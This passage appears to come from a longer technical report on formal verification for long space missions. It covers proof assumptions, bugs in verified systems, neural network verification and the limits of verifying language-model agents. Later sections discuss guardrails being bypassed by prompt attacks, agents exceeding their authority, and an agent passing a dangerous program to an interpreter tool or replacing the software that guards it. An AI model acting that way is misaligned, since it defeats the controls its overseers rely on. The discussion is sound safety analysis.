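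A flip in the test-mode switch would be much worse. The proof relies on the fact that no instruction can turn test mode on. If the program also never turns it off, test mode will stay on until a restart, and the transmitter may come on at any charge during that time. Facts that hold because nothing writes to a variable are easy to prove but fragile on a long mission, so it can be worth having the program rewrite such variables regularly, even though this is unnecessary under the proof's assumptions.

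Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each word, typically enough to repair one flipped bit but not two. Many systems therefore reread their memory at intervals to repair the first flip before a second occurs. This makes a proof's assumption that memory stays correct much more likely to hold, but two flips can still hit the same word between rereads, so a ten-year guarantee needs an estimate of how often that will happen.

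### Bugs at the edge of verified software

Unverified code usually surrounds a verified program and connects it to the network, the disk and the operating system. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) investigated how much trouble this code causes in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes in which several computers keep copies of the same data. Each had a machine-checked proof and was between 20,000 and 54,000 lines long.

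The researchers read the code and the specifications, identified assumptions, and guessed where something might be missing or wrong. They tested these guesses with debuggers, specially written test cases, and software that disturbs network traffic and file operations. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others, and they also looked for bugs known from unverified systems. They found 16 bugs:

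| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface code between the verified program and its surroundings | 11 | The server crashes if a request arrives in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tool can accept an incorrect program |
| Specification | 2 | Nothing rules out carrying out a duplicated request twice |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The last row is impressive because Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the computers keep their copies consistent. They found that even mature unverified systems had many such errors. The proofs had therefore removed the kind of error they were supposed to remove, and most of the remaining errors were in interface components, typically only a few hundred lines long.

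Chapar's algorithms assume a network that delivers every message exactly once, but its servers used UDP, a basic internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. If an update was lost, users of the server it was sent to would never see it, and they might not see later updates either. If an old update arrived a second time, it could overwrite a newer one.

Nine of the 11 interface bugs appear only when there is an event in the system's surroundings, such as a lost message, a crash, or one server falling behind the others. A short test may include none of these events, but most of them will almost certainly happen over years of operation.

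Three systems and 16 bugs are a small sample. Fonseca and colleagues also concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed problems elsewhere, such as in the operating system. Still, their results suggest testing the assumptions around verified code. They built a toolkit that tests only those assumptions, and it can detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) describes a more recent example of the same pattern. It quotes a tester who made 105 million runs of a program verified in the theorem prover Lean. The tester found no memory errors in the application code but found two bugs, both outside the part that the proofs covered.

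### The seL4 assumptions and the proof tools

The developers of seL4 have published what their proofs leave out. seL4 is a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with each other. Its proofs cover the C code and, on some processors, the compiled code as well. The main assumptions on seL4's list are:

- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (for ARM processors) are correct.
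- The hardware works as the model predicts and stays within its operating conditions.
- The code that manages the processor's caches is correct and does not affect the kernel's behaviour.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code bring the kernel into a correct initial state.
- Devices that can write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel.

The proof also makes an assumption about how memory behaves while the kernel runs. The developers proved a set of conditions to justify it, but they acknowledge that the theorem prover does not ensure that the set is complete, so human error is possible. The proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in the model, so it does not rule out leaks through timing.

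Several of these assumptions matter more on a long mission. The proofs begin after start-up, so a spacecraft that restarts ten times a year relies on the unproved start-up code a hundred times in a decade. A camera that can write directly to memory may be harmless when new, but if its electronics fail, it could corrupt even an error-free kernel. Replacing the processor could also reduce what is proved, because according to seL4's overview of the proofs, some properties are proved only for certain platforms and configurations.

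The proof no longer has to assume that the compiler is correct on processors where automatic tools check the compiled code against the C code. This check is valuable because compilers contain errors. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* reports that a search using language models found several dozen problems in the compiler for Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors. One problem let a program that used only Rust's safe features access memory it had already released. The search also found more than 100 bugs in the Linux eBPF verifier, which checks that small programs can run safely inside the kernel.

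General theorem provers are probably more reliable than that. Isabelle/HOL, which the seL4 developers use, requires users to trust only a small amount of code, and a separate program can recheck its proofs. The developers say that anyone worried about the proof should worry about the listed assumptions first. The study of distributed systems supports them, because the three tool bugs it found came from the scripts and libraries around the provers, though the researchers did not try to test the provers themselves.

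Some lists of assumptions are incomplete. A post from the Ethereum Foundation describes a project that used Lean to verify the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. The post lists the proofs' known limitations, then further gaps that people found only later.

### Contracts between components

On a large spacecraft, different teams are responsible for different assumptions. A *contract* states what a component guarantees and what it assumes. For the probe, the battery's contract might guarantee that the charge falls by at most 2 points a step, assuming that the equipment uses no more than a given amount of energy and the temperature stays between 0 and 30 °C. The software's contract takes the battery's guarantee as its assumption and guarantees the limit on transmitting. Whoever designs the heating is responsible for the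 temperature assumption. No component can guarantee some assumptions, such as the amount of sunlight, so engineers have to justify those by measurement.

If the battery's largest drain rises from 2 to 3, contracts let engineers look up which proofs relied on the old value. Contracts also let them verify one component at a time, which is why Chrszon and colleagues include this kind of reasoning among the remedies for state explosion.

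Without contracts, an assumption can easily have no owner. For example, Chrszon and colleagues deleted forbidden states from their model and left it to the finished satellite's construction, a control mechanism, or the operators' procedures to prevent those states. A procedure is probably the least durable of these over a long mission, because operators leave and their successors may not know why a rule exists.

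The requirements that NASA's Gateway team chose to write in MLTL were contracts of this kind, originally in English, according to Kosaian and colleagues. In MLTL, the software's contract for N steps might be:

G[0,N] (drain ≤ 2) → G[0,N] (transmitter → b ≥ 20)

This formula has a loophole. If the software breaks the limit at step 5 and the drain first exceeds 2 at step 1,000, the left side is false, so the whole formula is true and the software satisfies the contract. A better contract requires that, for every step k, if the drain has been at most 2 up to step k, the limit has held up to step k. Inductive proofs already give this stronger guarantee because they never use anything that happens after step k.

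The same change makes it possible to reason safely about components that depend on each other. Suppose a battery works only when warm, and an electric heater that runs on the battery keeps it warm. Their contracts might be:

- If the battery stays warm for the whole mission, it supplies power for the whole mission.
- If the heater has power for the whole mission, it keeps the battery warm for the whole mission.

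The two contracts do not prove that the battery will always be warm and supply power, because that argument is circular. A battery that is cold and dead from the first minute satisfies both contracts, since both assumptions are false.

Now suppose that if the battery has been warm up to minute k, it supplies power up to minute k + 1, and that if the heater has had power up to minute k, it keeps the battery warm up to minute k + 1. If the battery is warm and supplying power at minute 0, both conditions hold at minute 1, then at minute 2, and so on by induction. The argument is now valid because each guarantee extends one minute further than its assumption. The extra minute is physically reasonable because a battery does not freeze the moment its heater stops.

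However, if a fault cuts the heater's power long enough for the battery to freeze, both assumptions fail, and neither contract guarantees that warmth or power will return. A designer who expects such faults during a long mission needs another contract for recovery, which a second heater connected directly to the solar panels could satisfy.

### Getting the specification right

The last assumption in the battery example was that 20 per cent is the right limit. Suppose engineers chose it so that the probe could always survive a period of darkness. When the battery has lost a third of its capacity, 20 per cent of a full charge holds two thirds of the energy it once did, so the probe needs 30 per cent to survive the same darkness. Raising the arming threshold to 26 restores the proof that the transmitter is on only above 20 per cent, but that limit no longer protects the probe. With a limit of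 30 and a drain of 3, the threshold has to be 36.

Errors of this kind seem to be common. Chien writes that most anomalies in the autonomous software on the Earth Observing One satellite were systems-engineering issues that showed up in software, not basic programming mistakes such as misusing memory. A proof that the program handles memory correctly would not have prevented those systems-engineering issues.

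Chien also explains why specifications are such an obstacle. To verify that a planner produces valid plans, engineers need formal descriptions of the planner's model, the algorithm that uses it, and what counts as a valid plan. The last two take a great deal of work to write and often have no other use. They may also be wrong, so they need checking too, and this could continue indefinitely. Even the notation can be faulty. Kosaian and colleagues mention recent work that found an error in the original definition of a related logic for timed requirements.

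In practice, people stop when a specification is short enough to read carefully. This works best when the specification is much simpler than the program, as it is for a limit on battery charge. It works less well for a requirement such as "the rover chooses sensible targets", because nobody knows how to write a short and complete specification for it.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) gives some idea of how much a missing specification matters. The researchers studied logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule that it should follow but that may be only implicit in the code. They call these rules invariants. Help Net Security describes a test with 21 known bugs in four widely used open-source programs. The language model Claude Mythos 5 received the faulty source code, either alone or together with the rule that the bug breaks:

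| Method | Bugs found without the rule | Bugs found with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Code review | 11 | 20 |
| Fuzzing (trying many inputs automatically) | 0 | 1 |

A fourth method, *symbolic execution*, analyses many inputs at once by treating them as unknowns. It found nothing without the rules. With the rules, the model spotted 13 bugs while reading the code, but symbolic execution confirmed only two.

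The model wrote the informal proofs, and they were not machine-checked. The researchers counted a bug as found if the model submitted an input that made the faulty and corrected versions behave differently. They assumed such an input came from correct reasoning about the broken rule. The model had three runs per bug and up to 1,000 inputs in each, so it could in principle have succeeded by luck, although the failure of fuzzing makes this less likely.

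Memory is a bigger concern. When the researchers asked models about the bugs without showing them any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, but at most one of the 11 disclosed afterwards. If Mythos 5 remembered a similar number, some of its successes without the rule may have come from memory rather than from working out the rule. But memory can hardly explain how it found all 21 with the rule.

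The comparison probably also exaggerates how much an ordinary specification would help. The researchers already knew each bug, so they could supply the one rule that mattered. Engineers specifying a new system have to think of that rule among hundreds of others, before anyone knows what will go wrong.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to give similar guarantees for AI systems that act in open environments, among people and in situations nobody has listed in advance. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and others, proposes an approach with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. These correspond to the plant,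 the safety limit and the proof tool in the earlier examples. The guarantee is again conditional, and in an open environment most of the difficulty is in the world model.

Dickson objects to this in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Formal verification derives guarantees from completely specified rules, and physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of such rules. Even if they did, he argues, it would be very hard to get models and data about the starting conditions accurate enough to prove strong guarantees about the real world. He adds that engineers have understood these limits for decades.

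One reply is that a proof does not need complete rules. The docking proof does not model the chemistry of rocket fuel. It needs only a figure for the minimum braking the thrusters can provide, which engineers can set cautiously low. A proof can also handle uncertainty about the starting conditions by covering a set of them, as the rendezvous proof did. An incomplete world model is still safe to use as long as it allows for everything that can happen.

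This answers Dickson well for systems with a narrow physical task, but much less well for open environments, where a cautious model may have to allow almost anything. Suppose an AI system recommends new medicines. If the model allows every reaction of the human body that biologists cannot rule out, no new medicine will satisfy the specification. If it allows only the reactions biologists expect, the proof may not cover one that kills a patient. The same difficulty arises for a system that talks to people, because nobody has a reliable bound on how a person may respond to what it says. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether bounds exist that are both true and tight enough for the system to be useful.

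Another response is to restrict the system to situations the model covers and switch to a simpler, safe behaviour when observations contradict the model. But the system must detect the mismatch in time, and it needs a safe behaviour to switch to. A delivery robot can usually stop, but software that balances a power grid has to keep acting.

Progress in 2026 was mainly on the proofs themselves. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and the proofs concern ordinary software, not the behaviour of an AI system in the world.

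Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make a similar distinction. They discuss an Anthropic developer who asked a model to formalise some of the company's code and got 16 sets of corrections from a couple of short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but not yet an answer to whether the code is correct, because a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. As proofs become cheaper, they argue, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing the right models and assumptions. (They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the bugs in the three distributed systems support it.)

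Faster proofs could still help with the world model indirectly. A team that needs months for a proof has good reason to keep its model simple and avoid changing it. If a proof takes a day, the team can use a more detailed model and redo the proof whenever measurements show that the model is wrong. The team still has to take those measurements, and nobody yet knows which ones would be enough for an open environment.

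## Why learned components are hard to prove safe

The controllers in the proofs so far followed rules that a person wrote, such as when a docking craft must brake. A *neural network* is instead a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A computer sets the weights by *training*, changing them little by little until the formula gives good answers on a large collection of examples. Engineers use neural networks where nobody can write good rules, such as for recognising objects in camera images, and sometimes as controllers that choose how hard to brake or steer.

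If a network's weights stay fixed after training, it is a mathematical function, and nothing in principle prevents a proof about it. In practice there are several obstacles, and a long mission makes most of them worse.

### Nothing to prove against

Suppose a lander uses a neural network to classify landing sites as safe or dangerous from images. The limit is that it must never classify a dangerous site as safe. To prove this, someone would have to define "dangerous site" as a condition on pixel values, and nobody knows how. If somebody did, the lander could use that definition instead of the network.

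Researchers therefore prove a different property that they can define, most commonly *local robustness*. They take an image whose correct answer they know and prove that the network's answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. This is useful against noise, but it does not show that the network is right about any other image.

Another approach uses a second network in place of the missing definition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test problem in which a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. A second network generates each image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has only these four inputs, so the requirement can refer to the aircraft's position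 instead of pixels. However, the proof covers only images that the second network can generate, which might not include a wet taxiway at sunset, for example.

A similar problem in the competition concerns harmful advice from medical chatbots. Its designers convert each sentence into 30 numbers, generate rewordings with the same meaning, and draw the smallest box that contains all the results. The task is to prove that a network classifies every point in the box correctly. The proof may not cover a rewording that nobody generated, because it may lie outside the box.

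Specifications are much easier to write when the inputs are physical quantities. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five inputs describing the two aircraft, and the designers could write ten precise requirements. For example, if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not report that there is no conflict.

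### The number of cases

Most networks that researchers verify consist of *ReLU* units. Such a unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a total z, and outputs

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

A unit that computes ReLU(2x − 6) outputs 0 when x is at most 3, and 2x − 6 when x is larger. It splits the possible inputs in two, and its output is a linear formula on each side. A second unit can split each part again, so n units give up to 2ⁿ cases. Within any one case the whole network is linear, so a computer can check the safety limit quickly, but there can be far too many cases to check one by one. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which give up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these cases contain no inputs (x can't be both below 3 and above 5), but finding out which ones also takes computation.

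In 2017, Katz and co-authors proved that verifying such networks is *NP-complete*. This means a computer can quickly confirm a violation given the input that causes it, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds such an input for every network that has one, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

The reason is that a network can represent a hard logic puzzle. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. The network then needs two kinds of formula:

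- For the clause "a or b or not c", ReLU(c − a − b). If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is 1 when the clause is false and 0 otherwise.
- For each variable a, ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1). This is 0 when a is exactly 0 or 1 and positive in between.

The network adds up each kind separately, and the puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes both sums 0. A tool that could always verify networks quickly could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly. To check that the tools give correct results, VNN-COMP includes 100 networks made from puzzles with known answers. Each network has one unit per clause and two per variable.

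NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many networks are easier. The best tools first calculate a range for the total, z, going into each unit. If z always lies between 2 and 5, the unit never outputs 0 and needs no split. If z can range from −1 to 3, the tool can replace the unit with a simple over-estimate, such as an output of at most ¾(z + 1). If the limit holds even with the over-estimates, the proof is finished. Otherwise the tool splits one of the undecided units into its two cases and tries again.

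The number of undecided units therefore affects how hard a network is to verify more than the total number of units does. Some of the competition's problems come from a program that makes a network harder to verify by increasing the number of undecided units without changing the function it computes.

The competition is growing. Eight teams took part in the previous year, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and eleven in 2026. These are some of the 2026 results:

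| Test problems | Inputs to the network | Number of problems | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Invariants for control tasks | 2 to 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Robustness on small photographs in 100 categories | 3,072 | 200 | 160 |
| Robustness of networks trained for verification | 3,072 or more | 60 | 38 |

"Solved" means that the tool either proved the requirement or found an input that violates it. The tools have improved greatly on ACAS Xu, where some problems originally took days or never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems in under two minutes each, proving 139 requirements and finding violations of the other 47. The last two rows understate what the tools can do, because the people who proposed these problems favoured difficult images. For example, the team behind α,β-CROWN, the tool that solved the most 100-category problems, proposed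 those problems and left out images that a simpler method could already verify.

The competition also includes an image network with 138 million weights. The network's size alone is weak evidence of what verification tools can handle, because some of the problems allow changes to only a single pixel.

Training a network to be easier to verify usually makes it less accurate. One network in the last row of the table, which sorts small photographs into ten categories, was trained to handle brightness changes of up to 8/255 of the full range, or about 3 per cent. It classifies only 57 per cent of unchanged photographs correctly, whereas ordinary networks exceed 90 per cent on the same collection. A leading tool could prove that the network's answer was both correct and robust to such changes for 35 per cent of the photographs.

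### Small neighbourhoods and whole regions

An inductive invariant must still hold after every step from every state that satisfies it. So if a neural network controls the braking of a docking craft, the proof must cover every combination of distance and speed in the safe region. Proofs that cover only the neighbourhoods of chosen examples can leave other states in that region unchecked.

Suppose the craft moves in three dimensions, so its position and velocity are six numbers. Engineers prove that the network acts correctly in a neighbourhood around each of 10,000 example states, and each neighbourhood is a fiftieth as wide as the safe region in every direction. One neighbourhood covers 1 part in 50⁶ (about 16 billion) of the region, and all 10,000 together cover less than a millionth of it. A craft that starts in one of them will probably be outside all of them at the next step.

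The invariant problems in the table do cover whole regions. In each problem, a network describes a supposedly safe region, and the tool must prove or disprove that every state in the region obeys the limit and that no step leads out of it. Three tools solved all 12, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six.

These control tasks have at most six state variables, while a colour image of only 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers. No tool can examine every possible image. Most possible images are noise that a camera would never produce, but excluding them requires a definition of realistic images, which is again missing.

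### From one decision to a whole trajectory

The ACAS Xu proofs cover wide ranges of inputs, but each concerns a single piece of advice. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a long series of decisions and on how the aircraft move in response. To study collisions, a tool has to analyse the closed loop, in which the network's output affects the motion and the motion affects the network's next input.

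Most closed-loop tools compute reachable sets. They are subject to the wrapping effect described earlier, and they can also lose information about how the network's response depends on the state. Suppose a satellite's position error e is between −1 and 1 metre, and its network commands a correction of −e/2. The true error halves at every step. But if the software records only that the correction is between −0.5 and 0.5 metres, it must allow for a 1-metre error with a 0.5-metre correction in the wrong direction, which would make the error 1.5 metres. The computed range therefore grows by half at each step. After ten steps, the true error is at most 1 millimetre, but the computed bound is about 58 metres.

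Good tools preserve much of this connection, but a real network is more complicated than a formula like −e/2, so each step adds some error. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) states that the resulting guarantees cover seconds rather than minutes or hours. In ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for such tools, one standard problem is to determine whether a car with a neural cruise control keeps a safe distance for 5 seconds, and another covers 20 seconds of the motion of a swinging mass on a cart.

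A driver needs cruise control to be safe however long the trip is. A finite computation could provide this if the reachable set returned inside itself, as it did for the satellite that had to stay within 5 metres of a fixed point. But in their own test cases, Teuber and colleagues found that approximation errors kept the leading closed-loop tools from giving any guarantee without a time limit. (Their method, VerSAILLE, compares the network with a proved control envelope instead.)

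A study of spacecraft docking shows how much engineers may have to simplify a learned controller to verify it. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) modelled a 12-kilogram craft approaching another in two dimensions. The original network that controlled the craft had two layers of 256 units. Verifying it took a long time and often failed, because the craft sometimes flew steadily away from its target before turning round. The researchers trained a new network with two layers of 20 units, rewarded it for approaching directly, and reduced the maximum starting distance in training from 150 metres to 5.

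They then used k-induction to prove that from any state within certain bounds, either the distance to the target or the speed is lower after k steps. Each step adds another copy of the network to the problem, so looking 12 steps ahead involves 480 units. They had to divide the states into 71 regions. Half of the regions took less than two seconds each, but the slowest took 72 minutes, and those near the target were the hardest.

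This result does not prove that the craft reaches its target. Since the speed can't fall for ever, the craft must at some point get closer, but it might then move away again. Proving that it keeps getting closer would take a second property, which Mandal and colleagues left for later work. The result also doesn't cover a craft that drifts more than 25 metres away in either direction.

Four other attempts failed:

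- *Polar coordinates* describe the craft by its distance and direction from the target. This made the property simpler but the equations of motion too complicated for the tools.
- *Forward reachability* computes where the craft can go from its starting states. The team could not find a series of sets that ended entirely inside the docking region.
- *Backward reachability* starts from the docking region and looks for earlier states that must lead to it. It was difficult to make these earlier sets large enough.
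- *Grid reachability* divides the states into cells and records which cells the craft can reach from each one. The team had to show that the craft cannot go round in a loop, but they kept finding loops, even with smaller cells.

The loops may have been artifacts of the grid. If some state in cell A leads to cell B, and a different state in B leads to A, the grid contains a loop even when no trajectory follows it.

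One team did prove both that the craft would arrive and that it would obey a speed limit. They trained a second network alongside the controller as a certificate. Its value had to be low in the starting states, high in the unsafe ones, and fall by at least a fixed amount at every step until the craft arrived. When the verifier found a state that broke one of these conditions, the team added that state to the training examples and trained again. This is a considerable achievement, although the proof is for a simplified model with a small network and four state variables.

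### Rounding

Most of these proofs treat numbers as exact, but computers round them. In standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001 and rounds it down. If the computer does the subtraction first, the answer is 1. A network adds thousands of numbers in each layer, and different processors may add them in different orders, so the same weights and input can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

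Rounding errors in floating-point arithmetic can invalidate a proof about a neural network. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard found images that a network misclassified even though a verifier had claimed that none existed. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested gave wrong guarantees for some of these networks. An ordinary network is unlikely to contain such a detector, but the result shows that a proof about exact numbers need not hold for the deployed network.

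VNN-COMP changed its rules in 2026 for a related reason. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke a requirement only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a requirement, another could report a violation of it, and both could count as correct. Now a counterexample must break the original requirement with no tolerance to overturn another tool's proof. The organisers check counterexamples with one fixed version of the software, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this software also rounds, so the result in a case very close to the boundary may still depend on the machine.

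Engineers can allow for rounding by proving the limit with a margin that exceeds the largest possible rounding error. They have to calculate that error for the actual processor and order of operations. If a spacecraft switches to a backup computer with a different processor, they need to check that the margin is still large enough.

The verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools in the main part of the 2026 competition, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as some theorem provers already do.

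### When the inputs drift

If a proof is impossible, engineers can still measure how often a network is wrong. *Conformal prediction* turns these measurements into a guarantee about the next input, and it works for any network, however large.

Suppose the lander's network estimates the height of the largest rock in an image. Engineers test it on 99 images for which they know the true height and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If the next image comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has at least a 95 per cent chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest measured error.

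The argument depends on the new image being of the same kind as the old ones. Over several years, dust may collect on the lens, the sensor may degrade, and the lander may visit unfamiliar terrain. Suppose the errors were originally spread evenly between 0 and 100 centimetres, so the 95 per cent bound was about 95 centimetres. If dust makes every error one and a half times as large, any error that used to be above about 63 centimetres now exceeds the bound, which happens about 37 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent. The calculation cannot detect this change because it uses only the old images.

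New test images could restore the guarantee, but someone has to know the true heights of the rocks in them, which can be hard to measure on another planet. Researchers can also try to prove in advance that a network handles a particular change, but only if they expect that change. In one VNN-COMP problem, a second network generates slanted versions of handwritten digits, and entrants try to prove that a classifier still recognises them.

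Even without drift, a 95 per cent guarantee for each image allows about 50 failures in 1,000 images. A network that makes ten decisions a second for ten years would need a failure chance of about 3 × 10⁻¹² per decision to keep the chance of any failure in that time below 1 per cent. With n test examples, conformal prediction cannot guarantee a failure chance below 1/(n + 1), so engineers would need more than 300 billion examples.

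### General-purpose language models

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word. General-purpose models answer questions on almost any subject. An *agent* connects such a model to a computer so that the model can run programs and use the results.

Induction worked for the docking craft partly because its state was two numbers. A language model's next output can depend on all the text in its context. If that text is 100,000 tokens long and there are 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10^500,000 possible texts. For an agent, the state also includes files, web pages and anything else the agent can read or change. Nobody has found a short condition on this state that every step preserves and that implies the agent will do no harm.

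It is also unclear what the condition should imply. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how people break banks' encryption. The user could be interested in the history, asking an academic question, or preparing to commit a crime. A rule that allows the first two and forbids the third has to refer to the user's intentions, which the text may not reveal.

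The tools in VNN-COMP are far from handling such models. The competition's network for medical text has one hidden layer of 128 units. A separate language model, which the proof does not cover, converts the sentences into numbers. The competition also includes two image networks that use the *transformer* design, as most language models do, but their designers kept them to two and three layers so that tools could verify them.

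Evidence about general-purpose models comes from tests. Tests can reveal unauthorised actions before release, but an agent that stays within its authority on 10,000 test tasks may still exceed it on the next task. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) makes this point by comparing safety with provability. A single checked proof shows that a mathematical statement is provable, but safety means that no successful attack exists, which no finite list of passed tests can establish.

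A proof can sometimes establish that a system's safety limits will hold, as the inductive invariants in earlier sections did. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows why no automatic method can do this for every agent. Its example is an agent that runs a harmless program and then, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. The agent is unsafe exactly when the harmless program finishes, and no automatic method can determine for every program whether it will finish.

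For the same reason, no filter can block every program that behaves like a given dangerous one while allowing all others. A filter that blocks every program would stop the dangerous ones but make the agent useless. Franco and Gershenson also accept that a proof about one particular agent may be possible.

Real agents have limited memory and time, so a verifier can in principle determine whether one is safe if danger is defined in a way a computer can check. However, the worst cases are still too hard in practice. A verifier that can only observe an agent's responses may have to try every possible state of the agent's memory, and a memory with just 100 two-valued entries has more than 10³⁰ states. Reading an agent's internal description may help verify that agent, but the general problem is still at least as hard as verifying ReLU networks.

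### Vassilev's argument about guardrails

*Guardrails* are the rules and filters that stop a language model from responding to forbidden prompts, such as requests for help with making a bomb. Vassilev works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published his argument in May 2026. NIST summarised the conclusion as the claim that some prompt will always get past any finite set of guardrails. The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin:

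1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because one can always make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a number n. For each forbidden prompt x, consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, so the statement is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose a checker that accepts only true statements could verify a proof of this statement for some x. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until it found such a case, and output x.
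4. The search program needs only a fixed number of bits plus about log₂ n bits to store n. If n is a million, log₂ n is about 20. For large n, the program is therefore shorter than n bits, which contradicts the statement about x.

The checker can therefore never verify any of these statements, although infinitely many of them are true. This part of the argument is sound, but the conclusion about guardrails does not follow from it. The unprovable statements are about the length of programs that could output a prompt, and a guardrail can block the prompt without determining that length.

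Vassilev defines forbidden prompts as those that the policy classifies as unacceptable and blocks, and the search in step 3 needs a way to list them. The proof therefore assumes a method for identifying forbidden prompts instead of showing that no such method can exist. A guardrail that refuses every prompt is useless, but it is also finite and lets no forbidden prompt through. Any proof that guardrails must fail would have to assume that they also let useful prompts through, and this proof does not make that assumption.

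He extends the theorem to real models, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. Such models have finitely many forbidden prompts, so a perfect list of them exists in principle, though it would be far too long to write down.

Vassilev's practical conclusion may still be right. He cites a public competition in which prompt attacks succeeded against AI agents almost every time. Franco and Gershenson's result also supports the conclusion better than his own proof does, at least for filters that must recognise every dangerous program without blocking harmless ones. He recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. This advice is sensible for a chatbot but harder to follow for a spacecraft that engineers can rarely update.

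Despite these arguments, proofs about a restricted set of actions are still possible. For example, a language model could choose photographs and request transmissions for the probe that must not transmit on a low battery. A small separate program would turn the transmitter on only if the model requests it and the armed switch is on. The inductive invariant from the battery example would still hold after every step, whatever the model requests. The proof does not depend on the model's prompts, so it covers all of them, including those an attacker writes.

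The proof does not show that the model will choose good photographs, and it depends on the model having no other way to affect the transmitter. Franco and Gershenson warn that a list of approved tools gives little protection if one of them is an interpreter (a program that runs other programs), because the agent can pass it a dangerous program as data. If the model could install new flight software, for example, it could replace the small program that the proof depends on.

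## Checking or forcing a neural network to stay inside a proved envelope

The small program that guards the probe's transmitter enforces the limit whatever the language model requests, because the proof is about that program alone. Engineers can treat a neural network that steers or brakes in a similar way. They first prove that a control envelope, a rule giving the permitted actions in each state, keeps the system safe for unlimited time. This proof does not involve the network. They then ensure that the network takes only permitted actions, either by checking it in advance or by correcting its actions during operation.

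This division suits the available tools. A theorem prover can reason about unlimited time and curved motion, but it can't handle a network's thousands of weights. A network verifier can, though usually for only one decision at a time. That is enough here because the envelope's proof covers everything that happens between and after decisions.

### An envelope for cruise control

Teuber and colleagues explain the approach with a car following another car that drives at constant speed. Let d be the gap between them, v the speed at which the gap is closing, and a the following car's acceleration, which can range from −B (full braking) to A. The controller makes a decision at least every T seconds, and the safety limit is d > 0.

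This is almost the docking problem again, and the loop invariant is nearly the same: d > 0 and d ≥ v²/(2B), so the gap is always at least the stopping distance. The envelope permits three kinds of action:

- Full braking, at any time.
- No acceleration, if d − vT > v²/(2B).
- Any acceleration a from −B to A, if d − vT − aT²/2 > (v + aT)²/(2B).

The left side of each inequality is the gap T seconds later, and the right side is the stopping distance at that moment. An action is therefore permitted if full braking would still be enough at the next decision. (The third option has an extra condition for cases where the gap stops closing partway through the interval, because the gap is then smallest at that moment and not at the end.)

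Suppose that B is 5 m/s², T is 0.1 seconds and the gap is closing at 20 m/s, so the stopping distance is 40 metres. The envelope then gives the following:

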